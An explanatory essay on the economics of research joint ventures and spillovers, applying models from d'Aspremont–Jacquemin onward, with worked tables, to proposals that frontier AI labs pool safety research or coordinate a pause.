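# Research joint ventures and cooperative research among rivals, applied to AI safety

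## What cooperative research between rivals is, and why it is proposed for AI safety

A research joint venture is an agreement under which firms, often rivals, do research together or share its results while remaining separate companies. Semiconductor makers and drug companies have paid for joint research and exchanged findings while continuing to sell competing products. Economists have built mathematical models of these arrangements since the 1980s, chiefly to find out when cooperation leads firms to do more research and when it leads them to do less.

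Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face proposals to cooperate on safety research, which aims to make AI models less likely to cause harm. The labs compete hard for customers and investors, and each does its own safety research. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Whether such cooperation is a good idea depends partly on what goes wrong when each firm decides on its research alone.

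### Too little research, or too much

Suppose there are two bakeries on the same street. One of them could spend 10,000 dollars on experiments to keep its bread fresh longer, and the improvement would bring it 8,000 dollars. But staff talk, and anyone can buy a loaf and study it, so the other bakery would learn half the method and gain 4,000 dollars. Together the two would gain 12,000 dollars from an expense of 10,000. Yet neither will pay for the experiments alone, because it would lose 2,000 dollars.

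Economists call this leak a spillover and use β (beta) for the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches a rival without payment. β runs from 0, when nothing leaks, to 1, when the rival gains as much as the firm that did the work. For the bakeries it is 0.5. A firm's effective research is its own research plus β times its rival's, so if each bakery runs ten different experiments, each gets the benefit of fifteen (10 + 0.5 × 10).

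Rivals can also do too much research, judged by their combined profit. If the experiments still cost 10,000 dollars and nothing leaks, but the bakery that pays for them earns an extra 12,000, it will go ahead. If 9,000 of that comes from customers who used to shop across the street, its neighbour loses 9,000, and the two bakeries together gain only 3,000 dollars for the 10,000 spent. Duplication can have the same effect, because if both bakeries run the same experiments, they pay 20,000 dollars for one finding.

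Neither calculation includes the benefit to the people who eat the bread. Research that costs two firms more than it earns them may still be worth doing because it helps their customers, and an agreement to cut it back could make the firms richer and everyone else worse off. Whether there is too much research therefore depends on whose interests are counted, and much of the dispute over research cooperation comes from disagreement about that.

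### Ventures, consortia and precompetitive research

Two bakeries form a research joint venture if they hire one food chemist for a year, split her salary, share everything she finds and go on running separate shops. A research consortium is a research joint venture with many members and usually its own staff, budget or laboratory. Forty bakeries would form one if they set up a test kitchen with its own director and annual budget. The test kitchen would probably study why bread goes stale and leave each member to design its own cakes. The work on stale bread is precompetitive research, which means that all the rivals can use its results before they compete with separate products.

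*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) cites three examples of rivals cooperating only on research: ESPRIT, a European information technology programme; the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in the United States; and Japan's programme for very large-scale integrated circuits (VLSI). It contrasts these with agreements that extend to the product stage, where the partners also jointly control the results of the research. Firms usually defend these broader agreements by saying that ideas are hard to protect, so they can only earn back their research money if they exploit the results jointly. But partners who make product decisions together may also engage in product-market collusion, keeping prices up, or output or quality down, at customers' expense.

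D'Aspremont and Jacquemin built an example in which cooperation between rivals does not have to reduce research spending or production. As they described it, the common expectation was that cooperation would reduce research spending by removing duplication, and reduce production by adding monopoly power.

### Research first, then the market

Their example is a game in two stages, a form that most later work has kept. Each firm first decides how much research to do. Once both firms know how the research has affected costs, they compete for customers. Each firm chooses its level of research by working out how the market would turn out for each possible pair of levels. A bakery deciding how much to experiment would consider the cost of the experiments and the saving on its own loaves. It would also consider any saving that a neighbouring bakery would gain from its findings, since a neighbour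 with lower costs will bake more or charge less. Firms can cooperate at either stage, but economists have most often studied firms that choose their research together and then compete as before.

Economists predict how such a game ends by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each firm, where no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, if the two bakeries both advertise heavily and either would lose trade by stopping alone, they are in equilibrium, even if both would earn more by stopping together.

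The market stage has two standard versions. In Cournot competition, named after the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price adjusts until the total output sells. Each firm produces a little less to keep the price up, so both make a profit, though a smaller one than a monopolist would.

In Bertrand competition, each firm sets a price and customers buy from the cheaper seller. If the products are identical and cost the same to make, the firms undercut each other until price equals cost and profit disappears.

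The value of research depends on which of the two versions applies. Under Bertrand competition with identical products, a small cost advantage can win a firm the whole market, but a cost saving that both firms share earns neither of them anything. Frontier labs do not fit either version exactly, because they publish prices but their supply of chips limits how much they can sell.

### What safety research at a frontier lab consists of

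*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a frontier lab that divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among three uses: serving customers, capability research, which trains stronger models, and safety research. All three draw on the same chips, so safety research leaves less compute for the other two, even when researchers are keen to do it. Gan's baseline assigns half of compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety. These figures are assumptions for an illustrative scenario, not estimates of any lab's actual allocation.

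Safety research covers several rather different activities:

- Alignment is the attempt to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend.
- Evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.
- Monitoring means watching what a model does, and sometimes how it reasons. Google DeepMind (2025) has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers.
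- Protection against misuse includes safeguards that stop people from using a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), adds the ability to look inside a model and see what it is doing, and the willingness to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Holding a model back is more a product decision than research, and it can cost a lab sales.

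Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. A lab that shares such a technique makes its rivals' products better as well as safer. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are awkward to share because they involve information sensitive for national security, which could leak to the partners. The paper is about rival states, but rival companies seem likely to face both problems.

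Much of the rest is like the bakery experiments that nobody would pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets, and that basic research has to be paid for up front, so it infers that labs probably do too little exploratory safety research. One remedy it considers is compulsory insurance through a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures. Requiring labs to join would in effect put them in a research joint venture on safety, with results close to a public good. The inference that labs do too little of this research is reasonable, but it is based on general patterns in research of this kind, and a lab may have its own reasons to spend on safety, such as customer demand.

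Capability research looks more like research that is profitable because it takes customers from rivals. In Gan's model, each lab gains from being first and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The same company may therefore do too little safety research and too much capability research, and an agreement that helps with the first problem may do nothing for the second.

### Three things labs might agree on

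*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists many forms of cooperation, from testing each other's models to pausing development. For an economist, these differ mainly in which decisions the labs give up the freedom to make, and there are three main cases.

Labs can share results, such as alignment methods or reports of accidents and near-misses, while each sets its own budget. OpenAI and Anthropic did something like this in 2025 with a joint evaluation exercise, which Lawfare noted was limited to models already released to the public. Sharing avoids duplicated work and spreads good techniques quickly. But it also raises what economists call the spillover rate, β, which gives each lab a reason to wait for another lab's discovery.

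Labs can set research budgets together, for example by agreeing how much each will spend on safety or by pooling compute for safety work. The two bakeries could solve their first problem this way, since they would count the 12,000 dollars and not only the 8,000 if they decided together. But firms could also use such an agreement to lower their budgets. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has tried to make AI companies compete on safety. To the extent that it has succeeded, companies do some of their safety spending to win customers from rivals, and partners maximising their joint profit would want to trim that spending.

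Labs can also agree to slow development, which restricts capability research and need not involve joint safety research. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead considers a coordinated pause possibly the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and also the one most likely to raise antitrust problems, because it is formally an agreement between competitors to hold back products.

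One argument for a joint slowdown is that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both cooperate.

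Rival firms may have reason to restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back out of self-interest with no government involved.

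By Gan's estimates, an agreement on speed might reduce risk far more than an agreement on safety budgets. In his scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, five times the baseline, the probability would fall to 53.6 percent. A common rule on capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1 percent. Gan also complains that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

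I would not lean on the exact figures.

The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute. On those assumptions, five times the safety compute makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. If pooling made each unit of safety compute more productive, the gap between the two policies would narrow.

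Another limit of both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's is that the labs don't choose how much safety research to do. Gan fixes the safety share, and Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed at which the threshold rises. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, which is a point in favour of pooling. But when risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains possible even if progress is very fast. The older literature on research joint ventures doesn't have this limit, because it lets firms decide how much research to do.

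### Hopes and fears

Supporters of pooling research expect labs to duplicate fewer experiments, combine different skills and adopt good techniques sooner, and Felstead argues that a coordinated approach can reduce risk more than piecemeal improvements at individual labs. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told the US antitrust agencies in 2026 that collaboration between rivals can let firms take account of spillovers, though it can sometimes help a cartel. Critics give more weight to the risk of collusion. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a consortium of more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model for finding and fixing security flaws. Madhavi Singh has warned that members can secure their products before excluded rivals can, and that sharing information could dampen competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the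 industry should regulate itself, and observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

Even when labs mean well, sharing can spread knowledge and reduce effort at the same time. Suppose two labs each run ten different safety experiments and β is 0.5, so each gets the full benefit of its own experiments and half the benefit of the other's, equivalent to fifteen experiments. If they agree to share everything and each then cuts back to eight, both get the benefit of sixteen, although the total has fallen from twenty experiments to sixteen. If each cuts back to seven, both get the benefit of only fourteen and are worse off than before they cooperated. The question is whether pooled safety research, which rival labs fund, perform or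 share together, would raise their total safety effort or mainly reduce the rivalry between them.

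## Spillovers and the d'Aspremont–Jacquemin model

In the simplest model of research between rivals, whether two firms do more research together than apart depends only on the spillover rate, β. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin compared separate firms with a research cartel, in which firms set their research levels together to maximise joint profit but still compete for customers. The cartel does more research if β is above 0.5 and less if it is below. Later economists have mostly asked how far that threshold moves when the assumptions change.

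### The assumptions

Two firms make the same product. If they produce Q units between them, the price is a − bQ, so a is the price at which nobody buys and b is the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price. Each firm starts with a unit cost of A, and research lowers it. If firm 1 does x₁ units of research and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's unit cost is

A − x₁ − βx₂

and firm 2's is A − x₂ − βx₁. Each firm's unit cost therefore falls by its effective research.

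A firm pays γx²/2 for x units of research, so each unit costs more than the one before. With γ = 4, five units cost 50 and ten cost 200, so it is cheaper to split ten units between two firms than to do them all in one laboratory. The model also has no duplicated experiments, because whatever leaks from a rival adds to the firm's own findings. It therefore leaves out two of the usual arguments for a consortium, economies of scale and the end of duplication, and isolates the effect of spillovers on incentives.

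### Solving the market stage

The firms choose research first and output second, so the solution starts with output. Write c₁ and c₂ for the two unit costs. Before research costs, firm 1 earns (a − bq₁ − bq₂ − c₁)q₁. It expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens when a − 2bq₁ − bq₂ = c₁. Solving this together with the matching equation for firm 2 gives

q₁ = (a − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3b

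If firm 1's unit cost falls by one, its output rises by 2/3b. If firm 2's unit cost falls by one, firm 1's output falls by 1/3b, because firm 2 expands and drives the price down. Putting the research levels in place of the costs gives

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The last term is the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1's sales. This effect is negative when β is below 0.5 and positive when β is above 0.5. Firm 1's profit is bq₁² − γx₁²/2.

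### Choosing research alone and together

A firm deciding alone does more research until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which means (2/3)(2 − β)q₁ = γx₁. The two firms are identical and end up with the same level:

x∗ = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Firms that decide together also count what each firm's research does to the other's profit. For one more unit of research at firm 1, firm 2's profit changes by (2/3)(2β − 1)q₂. Adding this to firm 1's own gain turns 2 − β into 1 + β, and the research level becomes

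x̂ = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The two formulas agree when 2 − β equals 1 + β, which is at β = 0.5.

The threshold is the point where two opposite effects on the rival cancel. Suppose b = 1 and firm 1 does one more unit of research. A share β leaks to firm 2 and lowers its costs, which adds 2β/3 to its output. But firm 1's own costs fall by one unit, so it takes business from firm 2 and reduces firm 2's output by 1/3. On net, firm 2's output falls by 0.2 units if β = 0.2 and rises by 0.2 units if β = 0.8.

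A firm acting alone ignores both the harm its research does to its rival and the benefit the rival gets from what leaks. A research cartel takes both into account, so it does less research than firms acting alone when little leaks and the harm is greater, and more when a lot leaks and the rival benefits on balance.

### A worked example

Let a = 100, A = 50, b = 1 and γ = 4. Welfare in the table is the firms' profits plus consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid. In the social optimum, a planner chooses both research and output to maximize welfare.

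| | Research per firm | Total output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **β = 0.2** | | | |
| Separate firms | 5.7 | 37.9 | 1,306 |
| Research cartel | 3.6 | 36.2 | 1,260 |
| Full collusion | 4.1 | 27.5 | 1,064 |
| Social optimum | 9.1 | 61.0 | 1,524 |
| **β = 0.8** | | | |
| Separate firms | 3.8 | 37.9 | 1,377 |
| Research cartel | 6.1 | 40.7 | 1,504 |
| Full collusion | 7.1 | 31.3 | 1,275 |
| Social optimum | 18.9 | 84.0 | 2,101 |

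With high spillovers, the research cartel does 60 percent more research than separate firms, and customers get more of the product at a lower price. But the cartel still does only about a third of the research a planner would want, and it closes only about a sixth of the welfare gap between separate firms and the planner's optimum.

Separate firms produce 37.9 units at both spillover rates, although they do a third less research at β = 0.8. Their effective research is 6.8 in both cases (5.7 × 1.2 and 3.8 × 1.8), so their unit costs are the same.

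A research cartel raises the firms' profits whether or not it benefits their customers. Each firm's profit rises from 294 to 302 at β = 0.2, where the cartel cuts research, and from 330 to 339 at β = 0.8, where it increases research. So the fact that rivals want to set their research budgets together is no evidence that they would do more research.

Under full collusion the firms set output together as well as research. They do more research than firms in a research cartel, because without competition they keep more of the value of a cost saving. They also restrict output, and in both halves of the table customers lose more from this than they gain from the extra research. At β = 0.8, a policymaker who looked only at research would choose full collusion, even though it has the lowest welfare of the three market outcomes.

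The 1988 article reversed an inequality, so for low spillovers it wrongly ranked the research of fully colluding firms above that of separate firms. An erratum under the same title, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1990), corrected this. When β is 0.4 or less, separate firms come closest to the socially optimal level of research, as in the upper half of the table. Colluding firms overtake them at about β = 0.41. The 1988 article's threshold of 0.5 for the research cartel was correct.

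### When two equal firms are not a likely outcome

All these formulas assume that the two firms do the same amount of research. Irene Henriques pointed out in 1990 that this outcome can be unstable. Suppose bγ = 1, so research is much cheaper relative to its benefits than in the example, and β = 0.1. If firm 2 does one unit more research than in equilibrium, firm 1's best reply is to do 1.7 units less than in equilibrium. Firm 2's best reply is then to do 2.9 units more than in equilibrium, and the firms move further apart until one of them stops doing research.

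Leahy and Neary, in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries* (1997), derive Henriques's result as a special case of a more general model. With two firms and bγ = 1, the equilibrium between separate firms is unstable whenever β is below about 0.177. They read instability as a sign that the model's assumptions have failed, especially the assumption that the firms are alike. They think firms would most plausibly enter or leave the industry. The example above has bγ = 4 and is stable at every spillover rate.

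A research cartel has a similar problem. Stephen Salant and Greg Shaffer showed that even identical firms may want to do unequal amounts of research. A cost saving is worth more to a firm that produces more, so the partners may earn more by building up one low-cost firm than by keeping two equal ones. In this model, splitting the research equally maximises joint profit only if bγ is greater than 2(1 − β)². The example meets that condition too, but an industry with cheap research and few spillovers might not.

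Both objections limit where the comparison applies, but neither changes the threshold. They matter most when spillovers are low, which is when separate firms in the model do more research than a cartel.

### Unequal firms

Real rivals are seldom identical. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) simulates two firms, one of which has lower production costs, lower research costs or both, by margins from 5 percent to a factor of five. The industry as a whole behaves much as in the original model, but the two firms can disagree about whether to cooperate.

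They conclude that a firm with a large advantage only in research generally prefers to stay out of a research cartel, while its rival wants one. Joint profit is highest when the better researcher does extra research, which benefits both firms but which it pays for alone. If the advantage is in production, the stronger firm wants to cooperate and the weaker one does not. The paper's list of simulation results reverses these preferences, but solving the model with the paper's parameters supports the conclusion.

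The amounts at stake can be small. In their case where the firms have equal production costs but one pays five times as much for research, and β is 0.8, cooperation lowers the profit of the firm with lower research costs from 1,286.6 to 1,285.8 and raises the other's from 1,286.6 to 1,289.1. The higher-cost firm could compensate the lower-cost one and still gain, so an agreement between unequal labs may need a payment as well as a research plan.

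### What moves the threshold

The threshold of 0.5 depends on the products being identical. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, extended the model to any number of firms and used θ for the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. If firms compete by choosing quantities, the threshold is θ/2, however many firms there are. If they compete by setting prices, it is higher and rises with the number of firms. His formulas give these values:

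| Similarity of products (θ) | Quantity competition, any number of firms | Price competition, two firms | Price competition, five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Close to 1 | 0.50 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

When products differ, one firm's research takes fewer customers from the others, so it benefits them on balance at a lower spillover rate. Price competition raises this threshold, because customers get more of the benefit of any cost saving and research is more likely to reduce the firms' joint profit. With nearly identical products and price competition, a research cartel would do less research at almost any spillover rate. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) also found a higher threshold under price competition, and traced it to the part of the effect on joint profit that comes from spillovers, which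 has opposite signs under price and quantity competition. For frontier labs, the threshold would depend on how readily customers switch between models and how hard the labs compete on price.

Adding firms does not change the threshold under quantity competition, but it can change whether separate research falls below the social optimum. With two firms, it always does. With a third firm in the worked example and β set to 0, each firm does 5.2 units of research, above the optimum of 4.5. A research cartel would cut each firm's research to 1.6 units, far below the optimum.

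The order of decisions matters as well. In the original model, a firm does research partly to reduce its rival's output, since a rival produces less when its competitor has low costs. Leahy and Neary also modelled firms that choose research and output at the same time, which removes this motive. Cooperation then raises research whenever β is above zero. The 0.5 threshold therefore depends partly on the assumption that rivals see each other's research, or at least its effect on costs, before they choose output.

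Whether β is above or below the threshold matters as much as the threshold itself, and the 1988 model takes β as given. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that β depends on the kind of research, the product and the contract. Generic, precompetitive research tends to leak more than work on a specific product, and members of an agreement learn more from each other than outsiders learn from them. An agreement that makes members share everything raises β to 1.

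Firms can also influence β without an agreement. *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, by Buccella, Fanti and Gori, reviews models in which firms decide how much to disclose. Firms generally choose to share their research if they decide before doing it, and to keep it secret if they decide afterwards. This suggests that labs should settle what they will share before they start work.

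When no research leaks between rivals, they can end up doing research that lowers their own profits. In the worked example with β = 0, each firm does 6.25 units of research and earns 273, but each would earn 278 if neither did any. A firm that stopped alone would lose sales, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma. Buccella and colleagues find that this dilemma can disappear when the products differ, even if nothing leaks. Customers gain from the research in either case, because it lowers the price.

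How spillovers work may also matter. In the model, a fixed share of each firm's results always leaks, whereas a single discovery may either get out or stay secret. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) takes the second approach and gives a rival that has failed to innovate a fixed probability of obtaining a successful firm's innovation. Rabah Amir objected that spillovers should act on research effort rather than on research results. Hinloopen doubts that this would lead to fundamentally different conclusions.

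### Subsidies instead of cooperation

A government can also pay firms to do more research, as Michael Spence advocated in 1984. Spillovers weaken each firm's incentive to do research, but they also reduce the total research the industry needs to achieve a given fall in costs. If a subsidy restores the incentive, high spillovers can therefore become an advantage. Spence also suggested that cooperation might solve the incentive problem, though Leahy and Neary note that he did not analyse this fully.

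Leahy and Neary worked out the best subsidies for firms that cooperate and for firms that do not. In the worked example with β = 0.8, a government that can subsidise research but cannot control output does best by getting each firm to do 15.6 units of research. Firms that do not cooperate would do that much if they received 41.7 per unit, two-thirds of the cost of the last unit. Welfare would reach 1,736, compared with 1,504 for a research cartel without a subsidy. At β = 0.2, the best subsidised outcome gives welfare of only 1,323, which fits Spence's point about high spillovers.

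But the subsidy is expensive. The government would pay the two firms a total of 1,302 for research that costs them 977, because it pays the same rate on the early, cheap units as on the last and most expensive one. Leahy and Neary's measure of welfare treats the payment as a lossless transfer from taxpayers to firms. If raising taxes itself reduces welfare, the best subsidy would be smaller and its advantage over cooperation would shrink. The government would also have to know β and distinguish real research from other spending that firms relabel as research to collect the subsidy.

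Cooperation and subsidies can also work together. When β is high, a research cartel already takes account of the benefit to its members, so it needs a smaller subsidy than separate firms do. At β = 0.8, a subsidy of 31.3 per unit would bring the cartel to the same 15.6 units, and the total subsidy would fall to 977, which happens to equal the full cost of the research. At β = 0.2, the cartel would need about twice the subsidy per unit that separate firms need, because the government would first have to undo the cut in research that the firms had agreed on.

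Leahy and Neary doubt that governments should do much to encourage cooperation. In their simulations with quantity competition, welfare under a research cartel was usually not much higher than under full collusion. Cooperation also raises the industry's profits in any case, and by more when spillovers are high, so firms should need the least encouragement when cooperation is most useful. This profit argument is strong for similar firms that are free to cooperate. It is weaker for rivals as unequal as those in Lukatch and Plasmans's simulations, where one firm may lose unless the other compensates it. It is also weaker for firms that hold back because they fear antitrust law, since they may need legal permission even if they don't need money.

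## Research cartels and information-sharing ventures compared

A research cartel sets research levels jointly but does nothing to spread the results, so it leaves β unchanged. Many real ventures also share their results, and some share results without agreeing on budgets. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) treats joint decisions and sharing separately. Joint decisions change how much research firms want to do, while sharing changes how many firms benefit from each piece of research. According to *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000), the European government programmes ESPRIT and RACE required members to cooperate and share information, while Eureka required only cooperation.

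Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, crossed the two choices, which gives four regimes:

- **Independent research:** each firm sets its own research level, and a share β of its results leaks.
- **Research cartel:** the firms set their levels together, and the same share leaks.
- **Information-sharing venture:** the firms share everything (β = 1), but each sets its own level.
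- **Combined venture:** the firms share everything and set their levels together.

In all four arrangements, the firms still compete for customers. Kamien and colleagues found that sharing research results without coordinating research spending slows technical progress and raises prices compared with independent research. A venture that shares results and coordinates spending gives the highest total of profits and consumer surplus under Cournot competition, and in most cases under Bertrand competition.

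The result on sharing findings while each lab controls its own budget is awkward for frontier labs, because this is probably the easiest kind of cooperation to arrange.

### Why sharing alone weakens the incentive

In the two-firm Cournot model of the last section, a firm's output rises by 2/3 if its own unit cost falls by one, and falls by 1/3 if its rival's does. Profit depends on output, so these two numbers are enough to compare the incentives. Suppose β = 0.2 and firm 1 does enough research to lower its own unit cost by one.

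Under independent research, firm 2's cost falls by 0.2, and firm 1's output rises by 2/3 − 0.2/3 = 0.6. Firms in a research cartel also count the 0.2 fall in firm 2's output, which leaves a gain of 0.4. In an information-sharing venture, firm 2's cost falls as much as firm 1's, so firm 1's output rises by only 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. Firm 2's output also rises by 0.33, but firm 1 ignores that gain. Firms in a combined venture count both gains, for a total of 0.67.

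Sharing alone nearly halves the reward for research, and adding joint decisions to sharing doubles that reduced reward. Without sharing, joint decisions reduce the reward, as they always do in this model when β is below 0.5.

### The example with all four regimes

This table uses the same numbers as before (a = 100, A = 50, b = 1, γ = 4, β = 0.2).

| | Effective research per firm | Spending per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Welfare |
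|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6.8 | 65 | 62.1 | 294 | 1,306 |
| Research cartel | 4.3 | 26 | 63.8 | 302 | 1,260 |
| Information-sharing venture | 6.3 | 20 | 62.5 | 332 | 1,367 |
| Combined venture | 14.3 | 102 | 57.1 | 357 | 1,633 |

The combined venture does best on every measure that matters to customers or firms. Its effective research is more than twice that of independent firms, partly because each firm does more research (7.1 units instead of 5.7) and partly because each gets all of the other firm's results.

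When the firms only share information, each cuts its own research from 5.7 units to 3.1. Sharing makes up for most of the cut, so effective research falls only slightly and the price rises slightly. Welfare still rises because the firms save more than two-thirds of their research spending. Katz (1986) argues more generally, in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, that sharing can raise welfare by making research cheaper, even without raising effective research.

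Kamien and colleagues found in their 1992 article that effective research is lowest under sharing alone, but in the table it is lowest in the research cartel. The results differ because spillovers work differently in the two models.

### Spillovers in results and in spending

Spillovers apply to research results in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model and to research spending in Kamien and colleagues' model. In Kamien and colleagues' model, a firm benefits as though a share β of its rival's budget had been added to its own, with diminishing returns on the combined total.

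The difference is largest when firms share everything. In the example, a laboratory working alone gets 5 units of research for 50, 7.1 for 100 and 10 for 200. Suppose two firms spend 50 each and pool what they learn. If results spill over, each ends up with 5 + 5 = 10 units. If spending spills over, each gets 7.1 units, the same as a single laboratory spending 100.

The first answer looks too generous. If two laboratories with 50 each can find 10 units between them, a single laboratory with 100 could divide its staff into two teams and do the same. Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, argues that the model with spillovers in results is questionable when spillovers are large, because the firms' combined research then has increasing returns to scale. Amir, Jin and Troege (2008), in *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D*, turned this objection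 into a test of whether a given sum always reduces costs more in one laboratory than in two separate ones with natural spillovers between them. The model with spillovers in spending broadly passes, but the model with spillovers in results generally fails when research has diminishing returns. In the example, the model with spillovers in results fails when β is above 0.41, which makes both regimes with full sharing doubtful, along with the last section's figures for β = 0.8.

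The same industry can also be modelled with spillovers in spending. A laboratory working alone gets the same results for its money as before, and effective research still means the fall in each firm's unit cost.

| | Effective research per firm | Spending per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 5.6 | 51 | 63.0 | 291 | 1,269 |
| Research cartel | 3.6 | 21 | 64.3 | 298 | 1,233 |
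| Information-sharing venture | 2.9 | 9 | 64.7 | 303 | 1,228 |
| Combined venture | 6.3 | 39 | 62.5 | 313 | 1,328 |

Now effective research follows the incentives of the four regimes exactly (0.67, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.33), and sharing alone comes last, as in the 1992 article. A firm whose partner has already paid for research gets less from its own next dollar, because both budgets go into the same stock of knowledge. Each firm therefore cuts back much further than in the first table. Any division of the total of 17 between the two firms is an equilibrium, including one where a single firm pays for everything, so the model doesn't determine who pays.

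The combined venture still ranks first, but by much less. It lowers unit costs by 6.3 instead of 5.6, and each firm spends 39 instead of 51. Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2000) note in *Strategic Choice of Partners* that, in Kamien and colleagues' model, a venture reduces each firm's spending when spillovers are low and increases it when they are high. In the example, the change comes at about β = 0.33. If frontier labs pooled their safety research and their budgets then fell, the fall alone would not show whether they were learning more for less money or making less effort.

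Economists disagree about how deeply the two models differ. Lambertini and Rossini (2004), in *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers*, cite Amir as showing that a change of variable turns one model into the other. But Amir concludes that the models are fundamentally different, though changing the first model's cost function makes their outcomes agree. In this example, that means multiplying γ by 1 + β. A change of variable alone works only when there are no spillovers.

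Neither version lets firms choose which projects to pursue. *Research Joint Ventures* does, and finds that partners short of money can use a venture to avoid duplicate projects and spend what they save on a wider range of ideas. Two labs running nearly the same evaluations would resemble the case of spillovers in spending. If one lab works on interpreting a model's internal workings and the other on monitoring, their findings might add to each other, and the first table would be the better guide.

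### Price competition and better products

When firms compete on price (Bertrand competition), they keep less of a cost saving that they share, and none of it if their products are identical. With identical products, a combined venture would have no reason to do research, whereas an independent firm could still hope to gain a cost advantage over its rivals.

This probably explains why Kamien and colleagues' result holds in most but not all cases under Bertrand competition. In a two-firm version with linear demand, spillovers in spending and β = 0.2, the combined venture does more effective research than independent firms only if θ, the similarity of the products, is below about 0.78. Firms that only share information do less effective research than independent firms at any θ above zero.

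Cooperation can affect research that improves products differently from research that cuts costs. Yang's *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D* solves the four regimes for two firms that invest in quality and then compete on quantity. The combined venture again produces the highest spending, quality and consumer surplus. But sharing alone gives better products than independent research at every spillover rate below 1, the opposite of the 1992 finding.

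Yang's model has spillovers in results and very steep diminishing returns, so halving a firm's spending lowers its own contribution to quality by only 16 percent. If two firms each halve their budgets and then share everything, both end up with better products than before, unless β was already above 0.68. The case against sharing without joint budgets is therefore weaker than the 1992 article alone would suggest. That case is strongest when the partners' work overlaps heavily and their products are close substitutes.

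### Cost-sharing rules

Katz showed in 1986 that partners can get the benefits of a combined venture by agreeing on a rule for splitting costs, without setting each other's research levels. In Katz's model, firms first decide whether to join, then agree how much to share and how to split the costs, then choose their research levels separately, and finally compete for customers.

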